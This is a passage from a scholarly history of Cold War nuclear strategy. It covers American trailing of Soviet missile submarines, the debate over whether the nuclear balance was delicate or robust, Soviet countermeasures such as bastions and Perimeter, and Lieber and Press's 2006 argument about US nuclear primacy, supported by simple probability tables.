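| Submarines at sea | 90% chance against each | 95% against each | 99% against each |
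| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |

A navy that could sink 95 per cent of the submarines it attacked would be extraordinarily good at anti-submarine warfare, but it would still probably miss at least one out of 20, and a single Yankee-class submarine carried 16 missiles. To have a 90 per cent chance of sinking a fleet of 30, the attacker would need a chance of more than 99.6 per cent against each submarine. Thirty is a realistic number for a fleet that has put to sea in a crisis, since the 516 Soviet submarine launchers of 1972 would have filled about 32 Yankees.

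Besides being in contact, an attack submarine must also get the order in time and sink its target. If each of these three steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, as contact did for Batfish, the overall chance is about 86 per cent. The chance of sinking all of ten submarines is then 21 per cent.

The trails would not succeed or fail independently, because one storm or one change in Soviet tactics could break several at once. For a given average success rate, shared failures make it more likely that every trail holds, but also that many submarines escape together. An attacker who could choose the day could wait until most trails were holding, although the attack submarines would have to report this without revealing themselves. In a war that grew out of a crisis, the attacker might not be able to choose when to strike.

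Even a close trail did not guarantee a kill. Coté's rule of thumb is that a torpedo must be one and a half times as fast as its target to be sure of catching it. Soviet nuclear submarines could reach 25 to 30 knots, and the standard American torpedo ran at 26 knots until the much faster Mark 48 arrived in 1972. Before then, American crews had to reach a favourable position unheard or use nuclear weapons. Polmar and Moore report that trailing submarines were to attack when the missile submarine launched its first missiles or, under some proposals, when they heard its missile hatches open. An attack that started after the first launch could have limited the damage to American cities but not prevented retaliation.

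The United States came closest to being able to sink every deployed SSBN in the years of the Yankee class. The Soviet navy normally kept only a small part of its submarines at sea and planned to send out the rest in a crisis. Coté thinks both sides assumed that Yankees still in port when war began would never get within range, because American forces would destroy them in harbour or at the barriers. That left only a few submarines to sink in the open ocean. A former senior intelligence official told Green and Long that in the 1970s the United States could have "taken out the entire deployed" Soviet fleet on a signal. The claim is plausible for a surprise attack in peacetime, if "deployed" means a handful of Yankees. With five at sea and a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, the United States would probably have sunk them all.

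The Delta class, which first went to sea in 1972, was much harder to track. Its missiles had a range of 4,210 nautical miles, so it could reach nearly all of the United States from Arctic waters, where Soviet forces could protect it in defended areas called bastions. Much of this water was too shallow for the deep layer that carries sound to SOSUS. The U.S. Navy added hydrophones that it could lay at short notice and ships with very long towed arrays, and its attack submarines could still try to pick up a Delta as it left port. An intelligence veteran whom Ford and Rosenberg cite thought it very difficult to threaten a submarine for long without alerting it.

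The navy's confidence fell for a time. A senior intelligence official told Polmar that the navy had expected to beat the Soviet submarine force easily. New sources inside the Soviet Union, available from the late 1970s, showed that American submarines would suffer heavier losses than expected, so planners had to rewrite the war plan.

### Long and Green's case

Long and Green conclude from this history that second-strike forces have been much more vulnerable than most scholars believed. They think experts have twice made the mistake of assuming that such forces could not be found. In the 1950s most analysts at RAND assumed that the United States could not find Soviet air bases, but two colleagues with access to secret intelligence, Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, knew that it could. A programme called Wringer had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union,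 and spy flights added photographs. In 1960 Marshall wrote that Soviet bombers took six to eight hours just to load and were "sitting ducks". Once fixed bases had become easy to find, experts made the same assumption about submarines and mobile missiles.

For mobile missiles, the evidence begins with a directive that President Reagan issued in July 1985, the year Topol entered service. It ordered an urgent programme to attack "relocatable targets". According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile force. A special task force worked on the problem in two main ways:

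- **Intercepted signals.** A mobile missile travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and they have to talk to one another and to headquarters. Satellites alone could probably place a transmitter only within an area several kilometres across. If analysts could read the messages, they might learn over time which code name meant which launch site.
- **A stealthy drone.** The Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System was meant to fly over Soviet territory and watch the launchers continuously. It was extremely expensive, and the government cancelled it when the Cold War ended, before it entered service.

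Long and Green add that the terrain narrows the search, because a launcher weighing more than 100 tons can use only certain roads. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a half-megaton explosion wrecks a launcher at 5 psi, the overpressure formula gives a lethal radius of about 3.3 kilometres, so one warhead would be enough against a stationary launcher. But a 1988 air force study estimated that retargeting ten Minuteman missiles could take almost 12 minutes, and the flight would take about 30 more. At 30 kilometres an hour, the launcher could travel 21 kilometres in that time. The attacker would need about 40 warheads to cover the area if the launcher could have gone in any direction, but only seven if it could only have gone one way or the other along a known road. Attacking the 50 or so Topols normally on patrol, each moving separately, would therefore take about 2,000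 warheads in the first case and 350 in the second.

Nobody outside government knows whether the United States ever had location data good enough for the smaller attack. Censors removed all the text from the two pages in the NSA history on the agency's work against mobile missiles. The best public evidence concerns the rail-mobile SS-24. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that American satellites had found the trains by intercepting their coded radio traffic, and the intelligence historian Matthew Aid also thinks the NSA intercepted their communications. Long and Green infer that the same methods would probably have worked against Topol. That inference is weak, because trains can only go where there is track and the Soviet Union had far fewer rail-mobile SS-24s than Topols. Even if the United States had met its goal, 60 to 120 of the 243 Topols that existed in about 1990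 would have survived.

Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's article but expected defenders of the older view to object to its frequent use of words like "surely", "could have" and "likely". The objection is fair for mobile missiles, because much of that argument concerns what intercepted signals might have made possible. It is weaker for submarines, since Long and Green cite actual trails of Soviet submarines and commanders who described them.

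They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time, or on whether the United States ever had decisive superiority. Finding the targets is only one of several things an attacker must do, and they note that by the end of the 1960s Soviet silos were harder to destroy, more numerous and able to launch within minutes in a crisis. They leave to later work whether American leaders understood the intelligence or behaved more boldly because of it. These limits are hard to reconcile with their broader conclusion, since being easier to find does not make a force "far more vulnerable" if the enemy still cannot destroy it before it fires.

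### Was the balance delicate or robust?

Green took the argument further in his 2020 book, *The Revolution that Failed*. He calls a balance delicate if small technical changes could make the outcome of a war much less certain. Wohlstetter had required a retaliating force to clear all six of his hurdles, but Green thinks a state gains from each hurdle it raises against its rival, even if the rival can still retaliate. The rival loses confidence in its future forces and has to spend money to restore that confidence.

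In the exchange that Talmadge and colleagues published, Green cites a November 1976 State Department assessment that an American first strike in the mid-1980s, with the MX missile in service, could destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads. The officials who signed it considered this reasonably close to a disarming strike. But a tenth of the 1983 Soviet arsenal would still have been over 500 warheads.

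Glaser thought sensible precautions were enough to keep the balance robust. He pointed out that American submarines were never in serious danger, and that bombers and ICBMs protected each other, as the Scowcroft Commission had argued. He conceded that Soviet missile submarines had been more vulnerable than he and other scholars knew at the time, and that Soviet leaders probably had reason to worry about the future. But he thought the Soviets kept their ability to retaliate because their submarines and silos were vulnerable at different times. The submarines were most exposed while the silos were still safe, and they had become harder to attack by the time American missiles threatened the silos.

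Podvig estimates that only about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American strike in 1979, a year after the Batfish trail. This suggests that the two periods overlapped more than Glaser thought. Still, 300 missiles could have destroyed the United States many times over if the order to launch had reached them. Green accepts that the nuclear stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War.

Scholars still dispute the value of a partial advantage. Glaser doubts it mainly because even a reduced Soviet retaliation would have done damage that far outweighed anything the two sides were fighting over. He also found few records in which American officials linked their new weapons to a real ability to limit that damage. Green answers that the most relevant studies are still secret, and he has never seen a document that discusses the analysis of anti-submarine warfare in any detail. He adds that an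 advantage can reassure allies and divert the opponent's spending even if it doesn't win a crisis.

A second set of reviews, in *Book Review Roundtable* with an introduction by Mahnken, largely accepts that American leaders did not consider the stalemate secure. One reviewer, Scott Sagan, thinks Green gives civilian leaders too much credit for the policy that followed. In the 1980s officials discovered that military planners had defined "city" so narrowly that an attack meant to spare Soviet cities would have destroyed them anyway.

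Glaser has the stronger case on whether the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union, and Green on how Moscow behaved. If Moscow had felt sure it could retaliate, it would have had little reason to start work on Topol so long before the MX arrived.

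## Soviet fears for missile submarines in the 1980s and the response

In the 1960s Soviet naval writers had thought the threat from American anti-submarine warfare to their missile submarines was manageable. By 1980 they described it as formidable and expected it to grow during the decade. Their fear had a stronger basis than the American fears of a missile gap and a window of vulnerability, which concerned a capability that the Soviet Union did not have. The United States could find and follow some of the Soviet submarines, and in 1986 its navy announced that it would try to sink them even in a conventional war.

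### How Soviet opinion changed

The best dated record of Soviet opinion is what Soviet officers published. For *Soviet Perceptions of U.S. Antisubmarine Warfare Capabilities*, a study commissioned by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Herrick, Lembo and Hainline (1980) collected 853 Soviet publications on submarine warfare from 1960 to 1980. They drew a random sample of 50 from each of four periods and coded every statement about American antisubmarine warfare. They also closely read the items that seemed most promising.

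The two methods gave different impressions. In the random samples, the share of publications with anything substantial on American ASW fell from 24 per cent in the early 1960s to 16 per cent, rose to more than a third, and fell back to 20 per cent in the late 1970s. The subject hardly ever came up in propaganda before the late 1970s, which the analysts took as a sign of limited concern because Moscow had campaigned loudly against weapons that did worry it, such as the neutron bomb. But the close reading showed growing alarm about SOSUS, the American network of seabed microphones.

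| Date | How Soviet writers described SOSUS |
| --- | --- |
| Early 1960s | No threat within ten years, but perhaps the eventual answer to finding submarines |
| 1967 | Too limited to matter, according to the Soviet navy's journal |
| 1970 | Meant to cover the globe, but too imprecise to direct aircraft to a submarine |
| 1971–75 | Likely in time to detect a large share of SSBNs on open-ocean patrol |
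| January 1976 | "Highly effective" when it guides patrol aircraft |
| 1976–80 | A current threat |

The close reading is better evidence on this point, because most Soviet comment on SOSUS appeared in a few specialist articles that a random sample could easily miss. But Soviet admirals had reason to exaggerate, because they wanted ships that the army-dominated defence ministry did not want to pay for. In the early 1970s Soviet naval writers overstated the number of American attack submarines by about 20 per cent, and later they falsely claimed that the US Navy planned to build more than 70 small aircraft carriers.

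Even so, the published warnings came late. American submarines were already trailing Soviet missile submarines in 1970, when Soviet writers still thought SOSUS could not direct a hunter to its target. Either the writers did not know how exposed these submarines were, or censors kept them from saying so.

By 1980, on this evidence, Soviet naval officers believed that the United States and its allies could sink a crippling share of their submarines early in a war unless the Soviet navy prepared. Patrol aircraft guided by SOSUS threatened the submarines in the open ocean, and attack submarines and mines threatened them near home. One Soviet writer claimed that 200 of the new American CAPTOR mines, each of which releases a torpedo, could close the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The United States had reportedly received 1,000. But Soviet officers doubted that the US Navy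 would divert many forces from protecting merchant shipping to hunt SSBNs in the open ocean. They could also keep most of their SSBNs at home and send them out only after nuclear strikes had wrecked SOSUS. They feared heavy losses, but did not fear losing every submarine before it could fire.

Espionage probably added to the worry. John Walker, an American navy communications specialist, sold naval code material to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until the FBI arrested him in 1985. *The U.S. Submarine Fleet* (Fossedal 1985), a Heritage Foundation paper, reported allegations that Walker and his accomplices had given away the exact positions of American submarines on thousands of occasions. The Soviets could have compared such positions with the tracks of their own submarines and seen how often American boats were following them. But Soviet publications show no sudden alarm in the late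 1960s, so if Walker's material revealed the trailing early on, few people heard about it.

### An expected breakthrough

In the early 1970s Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, argued that submarines were getting harder to fight. He calculated that the Allies had needed 25 surface ships and 100 aircraft for each German submarine in the Second World War, and nuclear submarines were far more capable. McConnell (1985), in *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare*, found the opposite argument in Soviet writing from 1982. That September an article in the navy's journal pointed out that sinking one transport had taken 3.2 times as many submarines in the Second World War as in the First. It added that nuclear submarines had become so expensive that the hunter now had the cost advantage. In November a civilian specialist, G. M. Sturua, wrote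 that the United States was approaching an effective weapon against ballistic missile submarines. McConnell inferred from the way Soviet writers used the phrase "near future" that Sturua meant by the end of 1985.

McConnell believed that Soviet writers routinely described their own plans as American ones, so he took their warnings as a sign that Moscow expected a breakthrough of its own, possibly with satellites, rather than as fear. His rule is almost impossible to test, because it treats every complaint about an American threat as evidence of a Soviet weapon. The dates also fit a simpler explanation, that the Soviets feared what the US Navy said it planned to do. In April 1982 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, told a Finnish newspaper that his navy should go on the offensive in the Norwegian and Barents Seas. Soviet articles about an American threat to the SSBNs in those waters began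 to appear in June.

The Soviet navy made no breakthrough against American missile submarines, and Breemer (1989), in *The Soviet Navy's SSBN Bastions*, judged that it could achieve little more than token success against them. Green and Long's *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017) argues that the Soviet fear was real, and that Soviet leaders saw American counterforce improving and did not trust mutual assured destruction to last. This agrees with the estimates of retired Soviet officers, who told Hines that they could have launched few missiles after an American attack.

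### What American officials said

Soviet readers could learn from public American statements that their SSBNs might be targets. Perse (1986) reviewed congressional testimony and defence reports from 1970 to 1985 in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*. In February 1965 the United States had officially stopped planning to limit damage to itself, but its admirals continued to describe operations that would threaten SSBNs. In 1976 Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy, who ran the navy's ASW programmes, told Congress that in a war the navy could not tell missile submarines from attack submarines. A year later another admiral said all enemy submarines would be "fair game".

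The Carter administration tried to deny it, declaring in its arms control statement for the 1980 budget year that US policy was not to develop a capability against SSBNs. The following year's statement ruled out only a disarming first strike, and by the 1983 budget year the Reagan administration had dropped the denial. In March 1982 Lehman told Congress that sinking SSBNs would help end a nuclear war. In May 1985 he said publicly that American submarines would attack Soviet SSBNs in the first five minutes of a war.

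For decades the US Navy had expected Soviet submarines to attack Atlantic shipping, as German ones had. According to Ford and Rosenberg, intercepted communications and agents close to the Soviet leadership showed in the late 1970s that this expectation was wrong. A 1982 National Intelligence Estimate ranked the protection of ballistic missile submarines first among the Soviet navy's wartime tasks and attacks on shipping last of four. The US Navy built its Maritime Strategy on that finding. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Navy Capstone Strategies Concepts 1981 1990* dates the first version, a secret briefing, to November 1982.

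Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, published an open version in January 1986. The war would have three phases:

1. American submarines and patrol aircraft move towards Soviet waters early, so that Soviet attack submarines have to fall back and guard the SSBNs.
2. The navy fights its way forward and attacks all Soviet submarines, including SSBNs.
3. It completes the destruction of the Soviet fleets and continues to sink SSBNs.

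Watkins aimed to end the war on good terms by "changing the nuclear balance in our favor". American analysts believed that Soviet leaders constantly compared the two sides' nuclear forces, even during a conventional war. If the balance shifted against them every day, they would see less to gain from using nuclear weapons and more reason to stop fighting.

The US Navy's plan to attack Soviet missile submarines was not a plan for nuclear primacy. Commander Ackley, a retired American naval officer, counted 62 modern Soviet SSBNs in a 1985 essay for the U.S. Naval Institute. Sinking three-quarters of them would have left 15 or 16, with at least 12 missiles each, or about 180 in all. The Soviet Union also had almost 1,400 ICBMs in silos, and a campaign that took weeks would have given Moscow plenty of time to fire.

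Ford and Rosenberg nevertheless list reducing the nuclear threat to the United States among the plan's purposes. Bradford Dismukes, who ran a research group at the Center for Naval Analyses that advised the navy, rejected this in an interview with Filipoff, *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*. He said the navy never claimed to be protecting the American homeland. His reason, which the arithmetic supports, was that a small fraction of the Soviet land-based missiles could have destroyed it.

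Missile defence made the threat look worse to Moscow. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to develop a shield against ballistic missiles. Burke (2020), in *Analogous Response Redux*, argues that Soviet planners saw the campaign against SSBNs as the naval part of this programme, because every submarine sunk would leave fewer missiles for the shield to stop. The inference is reasonable, but Burke supports it mainly with American histories of the Maritime Strategy rather than Soviet documents.

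During a US Navy exercise with three aircraft carriers in the Pacific in April and May 1983, American aircraft reportedly made mock bombing runs over Zeleny, a small Soviet-held island near Japan. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded by ordering his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border. American submarines also reportedly practised sinking SSBNs under the Arctic ice.

### The argument over escalation

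Critics thought the plan could start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. In CIMSEC's *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*, a former navy strategist sums up their main point: Soviet leaders who were losing their SSBNs might fire the missiles before they lost them. Another critic, in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series*, feared that Moscow would see the sinkings as the first phase of a nuclear attack on its forces. This would have undermined NATO's plan to fight without nuclear weapons for as long as it could. The Federation of American Scientists (1986) asked whether a president would have any choice once the navy had built such operations into its plans. Murphy's testimony suggests that the president would not, because the navy could not spare one kind of submarine if it could not tell the two kinds apart.

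Navy planners replied that the threat would make war less likely, because Soviet leaders would have one more reason not to start a conventional war if they knew in advance that they would lose SSBNs in it. Dismukes did not think the strategy was desirable, but he thought the alternative was worse. NATO had threatened to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army was about to win in Europe. Attacking SSBNs with torpedoes would use the West's advantage at sea to put pressure on Moscow before NATO resorted to nuclear weapons.

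The critics' warning was weaker while Soviet ICBMs were safe, because Moscow could lose many submarines and still retaliate. But American missiles able to destroy silos began entering service in 1986, which made the submarines more valuable as a reserve. The navy's argument had a more serious problem, because if SSBNs mattered so much that losing them would make Soviet leaders stop a war, they also mattered enough to make those leaders consider firing their missiles. Admiral William Small, who had overseen much of the planning, later said that nobody knew whether the strategy would be destabilising, and that it was only an option for a president to consider. Some commentators suspect that it was partly a bluff to make Moscow spend more on defending its northern waters, though even a bluff would have been dangerous if Soviet leaders believed it during a crisis.

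### How the Soviet Union protected its submarines

The main Soviet measures fall between 1972 and 1991, and most of them came before Watkins published his plan.

| Measure | Date | Danger it reduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delta submarines with long-range missiles | First at sea 1972, operational 1973 | Detection on the way to the open ocean |
| Bastions guarded by the rest of the fleet | From about 1973 | Attack submarines near Soviet waters |
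| Typhoon submarines able to break through ice | Early 1980s | Aircraft and surface ships |
| Akula attack submarines, much quieter than earlier ones | 1983–86 | Passive sonar |
| Perimeter launch system | On duty in 1985 | Loss of the order to fire |
| Launch of all 16 missiles in under four minutes | August 1991 | Sinking partway through a launch |

Missile range mattered most because it let the Deltas stay in the bastions, where SOSUS and patrol aircraft were much less effective against them. Dismukes dates the bastions from 1973 and says American intelligence agencies took about eight years to recognise them, although analysts at his own centre had described them in the 1970s.

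Ice gave further protection because aircraft cannot drop sonobuoys through it and surface ships cannot follow. That left attack submarines as the only American forces that could do much there. The Typhoon, a very large submarine with 20 missiles, had a hull and sail designed for breaking through the ice to launch. In late 1984 the American trade press reported that Soviet submarines could now fire through the Arctic ice cap. Ackley thought the ice would also interfere with an attacker's sonar and torpedoes, though low-frequency sound travels well in Arctic water. The US Navy ran war games on Arctic submarine warfare and planned its first sustained anti-submarine exercise there for 1985.

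Noise had been the biggest weakness of Soviet submarines, but they quickly became quieter in the 1980s. Designers covered new submarines with a coating several inches thick that absorbed sonar pulses. The Akula, an attack submarine that could guard the SSBNs, was nearly as quiet as its American counterparts. In 1987 the retired Admiral Wesley McDonald called the Typhoon the quietest submarine anyone had built. A quieter target forces the hunter to come closer or to send out sonar pulses, and either makes the hunter easier to find. Dismukes thought the Akula might in time have made the whole campaign against SSBNs infeasible.

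Perimeter dealt with a different danger, that surviving forces would never get the order to fire. David Hoffman, the journalist who helped bring Kataev's papers to the West, describes the system in *The Dead Hand* (2009). It was semi-automatic, and Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the high command was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting the launch order to the remaining missiles. Soviet engineers tested the system in November 1984, and it went on duty early the next year.

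The Soviet Union started work on Perimeter in the 1970s, so it was not a response to the Maritime Strategy. The danger to command posts became more urgent when the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Burke gives their flight time as five to six minutes.

On 6 August 1991 a Delta IV submarine fired all 16 of its missiles in less than four minutes. Dismukes sees this as the clearest response to the American plan. A torpedo at 55 knots covers less than four nautical miles in that time, so an American submarine that waited for the first launch would have to be very close to stop even the last missile. The test also supports the critics' warning about escalation, because it showed how a missile submarine under attack could fire everything before it sank.

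Soviet leaders sometimes accepted more risk to their submarines in exchange for a shorter missile flight time. In late 1983 they announced that they would answer the Pershing II by sending missile submarines closer to the United States, and the patrols began in 1984. Rear Admiral John Butts, the director of US naval intelligence, told Congress in 1985 that the forward patrols made the Delta-class submarines easier for American forces to attack.

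Dismukes describes the Soviet reaction to the 1986 announcement as business as usual. Perse also concluded that Watkins had only made explicit what Soviet officials had long assumed. The two judgements are not independent, because Dismukes directed the programme that issued Perse's study. But nearly every countermeasure was in service or under construction by 1986, which supports both judgements.

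### Breemer's doubts about the bastions

Most Western analysts explained the bastions in one of three ways: Soviet doctrine required a reserve of missiles for late in a war, noisy submarines could not survive in the open ocean, or the Soviet navy needed a mission to justify a large fleet. Breemer found problems with all three. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had never acknowledged a bastion strategy and called it "strictly a Western construct".

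His argument that noise did not cause the bastions bears most directly on Soviet fears. Being trailed in peacetime, he reasoned, did the submarines no harm unless Moscow expected an attack without warning, and if it did, keeping most of its SSBNs in a few crowded harbours was about the worst possible defence. If noise had been the reason, the much quieter Typhoon should have patrolled the open ocean, but it stayed close to home.

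The point about harbours is a good one. The Soviet arrangement made sense only if there was time to send the submarines out during a crisis, so fear of a surprise attack cannot explain it. The argument from the Typhoon is weaker, because a submarine whose missiles can reach the United States from the Barents Sea gains little by leaving, however quiet it is. Noise may have driven the Soviet navy back to home waters, but once its missiles had enough range, it had no reason to go back out. Ackley made a similar mistake in 1985, when he expected quieter Soviet submarines to leave the bastions for the open ocean.

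Breemer also asked why submarines hiding under ice would need battlecruisers and aircraft carriers to protect them, and how a command system supposedly too weak to manage ocean patrols could coordinate dozens of escorts. Those objections suggest that the navy's ambitions shaped its fleet, but they do not show that the bastions were imaginary. Breemer had argued that the evidence was mostly inference, but Ford and Rosenberg later disclosed that secret sources had confirmed the Soviet plan to defend SSBNs near home. The sources' reporting on the reasons for the plan is still classified.

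### The American version of the same fear

While Soviet officers worried about SOSUS, some Americans predicted that the Soviet Union would soon find American submarines. Fossedal's November 1985 paper quotes Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who thought it "just a matter of time" before submarines became visible, possibly by 1990 and probably by 1995.

The forecast depended on synthetic aperture radar, which combines many radar readings from a moving satellite into one detailed image. A submerged submarine disturbs the layers of water around it, which can set off internal waves that very slightly change the pattern of ripples on the surface. In principle, a satellite could detect that change. Fossedal thought 25 to 50 satellites in the right orbit could monitor the oceans, and reported that a Soviet space station had already tracked Soviet submarines about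 300 feet down.

American agencies disagreed about how serious this was. The US Navy told Congress that such radars could not detect its submarines. The CIA dissented, and the National Security Agency reported that the Soviet tests had worked. Even so, the official estimate was that either side would need a technological breakthrough to find missile submarines at sea. When senators asked Robert Gates of the CIA whether American policy should assume that the submarines were relatively safe, he said no. The navy had an obvious interest in reassuring Congress. Fossedal also had a stake in the debate, since he had co-written a book in favour of missile defence and his first recommendation was to speed up the Strategic Defense Initiative.

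Skeptics objected that the radar would produce too many false alarms. Fossedal replied that with ten false alarms for every real submarine, an attack on 15 to 20 submarines would take 300 warheads instead of 60. The correct figure is about 660, because ten false contacts for each real one would multiply the targets by 11. The Soviet Union had enough warheads even for that. A bigger problem was his claim, attributed to Reagan's science adviser, that a nuclear explosion might disable a submarine anywhere within 100 miles. That radius covers more than 31,000 square miles, whereas Nitze's 1974 illustration had assumed only 300. If Nitze was closer to the truth, the attacker needed a far more precise and recent position than Fossedal allowed for.

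Both of Wood's dates passed without the breakthrough, and the Soviet Union broke up without deploying such a satellite network. Decades later, Sanchez reviewed space-based sensors and other new detection methods in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* and concluded that none poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are survivable today.

Lehman gave a more modest and accurate warning in the summer of 1985, when he said that the American lead in acoustic detection had shrunk from perhaps 15 years to no more than five. The arrival of the Akula supports him. But quieter Soviet submarines were mainly harder for the United States to find, and did not give the Soviet Union a way to find all the American ones.

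### How well founded the fear was

The Soviet fear was much better founded than the fear of a window of vulnerability. American submarines had followed Soviet SSBNs for weeks at a time, and American commanders intended to sink the SSBNs in a war. Soviet planners were right that they would lose submarines, perhaps many, but by the 1980s the US Navy had little prospect of destroying all of them before any could fire.

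Soviet writers also got the timing wrong, but they warned too late, whereas Nitze and Team B had warned too early. They did not call SOSUS a current threat until the late 1970s, about a decade after American submarines had begun regular trailing. By then the Delta had removed much of the danger. If planners privately held the same views, the warning came too late to be much use as a forecast.

The Soviet Union overcame the vulnerability of its missile submarines because its engineers had started work on longer-range missiles before its writers became alarmed. Quieter designs and patrols under the ice then made the remaining submarines harder to attack just as the US Navy was adopting a plan to attack them.

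Nobody tested whether sinking SSBNs would have made Soviet leaders end a war. In peacetime the American threat gave Moscow a reason to keep much of its fleet near home, but Moscow had chosen to do that more than ten years before Watkins's announcement. The Soviet Union made the clearest political use of missile submarines in these years with the patrols it began off the American coast in 1984, when American ASW was supposed to be at its most threatening.

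## The 2006 argument that the United States was near nuclear primacy

In 2006, the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that a surprise attack by the United States would have a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon that could reach the country, and that China was even more exposed. *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* presented the argument to general readers in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Their longer article, *The End of MAD?*, described the model in detail in the journal International Security that spring.

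### What START left in place

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which produced a treaty in July 1991, are part of the background to the 2006 argument. In *Negotiating Primacy*, James Cameron argues that American negotiators used these talks to shift the nuclear balance in their country's favour. The American and Soviet governments both claimed to want "strategic stability". In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had defined stability as a situation in which neither side has much incentive to start a war, which requires both sides to have forces that can survive an attack. The Reagan administration applied the idea mostly to Soviet weapons. It called large silo-based missiles destabilising. It described its own new submarine missiles, bombers and cruise missiles as stabilising because they were likely to survive, but played down how well they could destroy Soviet silos. A Soviet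 general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles".

The Soviet Union gave way on almost every point.

| Issue | Soviet position in 1985 | Outcome in 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SS-18 heavy missiles | No special cuts | Halved, from 308 to 154 |
| Missile defence | New limits, or no cuts in offensive weapons | No new limits |
| Long-range cruise missiles on bombers | Ban | Allowed; a B-52 counted as ten missiles but could carry 20 |
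| Long-range cruise missiles at sea | Ban | Outside the treaty's limits; each side declared its plans for nuclear ones, up to 880 |
| Mobile ICBMs | Allow | Allowed |

The treaty nominally limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but an internal Soviet analysis found that the counting rules would let the United States deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had frankly told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

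Cameron's documents are good evidence of what the Americans wanted, but the treaty did not by itself make Russia vulnerable. Moscow kept an enormous arsenal of 7,400 warheads. It also kept its mobile missiles, which Washington had at first wanted to ban and which American officials admitted among themselves they had no effective way to target. The treaty mattered for the 2006 argument because it put few limits on the weapons that Lieber and Press later used in their model, such as the Trident II submarine missile, stealth bombers and cruise missiles.

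### Russian decay and American upgrades

The larger change followed the Soviet collapse. Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, date it to 1991, when Moscow sharply cut its submarine and mobile-missile patrols and its warning network began to decay. A mobile missile that stays in its garage is easier to destroy than a missile in a silo, so the concession the Soviet Union had won in START lost much of its value.

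By 2006, according to Lieber and Press, Russia had 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers than the Soviet Union had in its last days, 58 per cent fewer ICBMs and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines. Russian submarines made about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, while American submarines made about 40. More than 80 per cent of Russia's silo-based missiles were past their original service lives.

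In *Open to question*, a letter to Foreign Affairs, Podvig (2006) objected that similar statistics would make the American arsenal look as bad as Russia's, because the United States had cut its bombers by 66 per cent and its ICBMs and missile submarines by half or more. He also thought the evidence of Russian decay was selective. Russian bombers had taken part in four major exercises in 2005, missiles that had stood in silos for 25 years still flew successfully, and the new Topol-M missile had failed only one of its 15 flight tests.

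These corrections are fair but do not affect the main point much. Cuts on both sides favour an attacker whose remaining weapons become more accurate, because he has fewer targets to hit. American weapons had improved a great deal. Trident II missiles had replaced less accurate ones on the submarines, and many carried more powerful warheads. The Congressional Research Service (2006) counted 500 Minuteman ICBMs with 1,200 warheads. The air force was replacing their guidance systems and planned to fit some with warheads from the MX missiles it had just retired. The navy had also moved more of its submarines to the Pacific, where Russian radar coverage was weakest.

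### How the model worked

Lieber and Press used standard unclassified formulas to model a nuclear attack. According to James Wirtz's letter in the exchange that Lantis and colleagues published, they assigned 2,890 American weapons to 799 Russian targets, an average of between three and four per target. They assigned the most accurate weapons to the most hardened targets, and the fastest to arrive to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They also assigned at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile to each Russian weapon system, so that Moscow would have almost no warning.

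The result depended mainly on what the two sides were doing when the attack began:

- **American forces** were on full alert, with bombers armed and submarines in position, and Russia had not noticed the preparations.
- **Russian submarines** were in port, or the US Navy sank the one that was at sea.
- **Russian mobile missiles**, 291 Topols, were all in their 40 garrisons. In another version about nine were outside, but American satellites had found them.
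- **Russian bombers** were at two bases, with their nuclear weapons stored elsewhere.
- **Russian commanders** launched nothing before the first American warheads landed.

The model left out attacks on Russian command posts, which would have made a real attack more effective. On these assumptions, the United States had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. The result held when the inputs were changed to make American weapons 20 per cent less accurate or only 70 per cent reliable, or Russian silos 50 per cent harder.

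The reliability test is the easiest to check. Lieber and Press's figures for the whole ICBM force, less the 291 Topols, imply about 250 missiles in silos. If every warhead that works destroys its silo, failures are independent, and reliability is 70 per cent, a silo survives *n* warheads with probability 0.3ⁿ.

| Warheads per silo | Silos left out of 250, on average | Chance that none is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
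| 3 | 6.8 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 83% |

The United States had enough warheads for this. Six per silo would take 1,500 of the 2,890, and many of the other targets were soft or close together. But it would have to land five or six warheads on each silo without the first explosions destroying the later ones. In the 1980s, this problem had already raised doubts about using even two warheads per silo. American crews could reduce the number needed by replacing missiles that failed at launch, though this would take some time.

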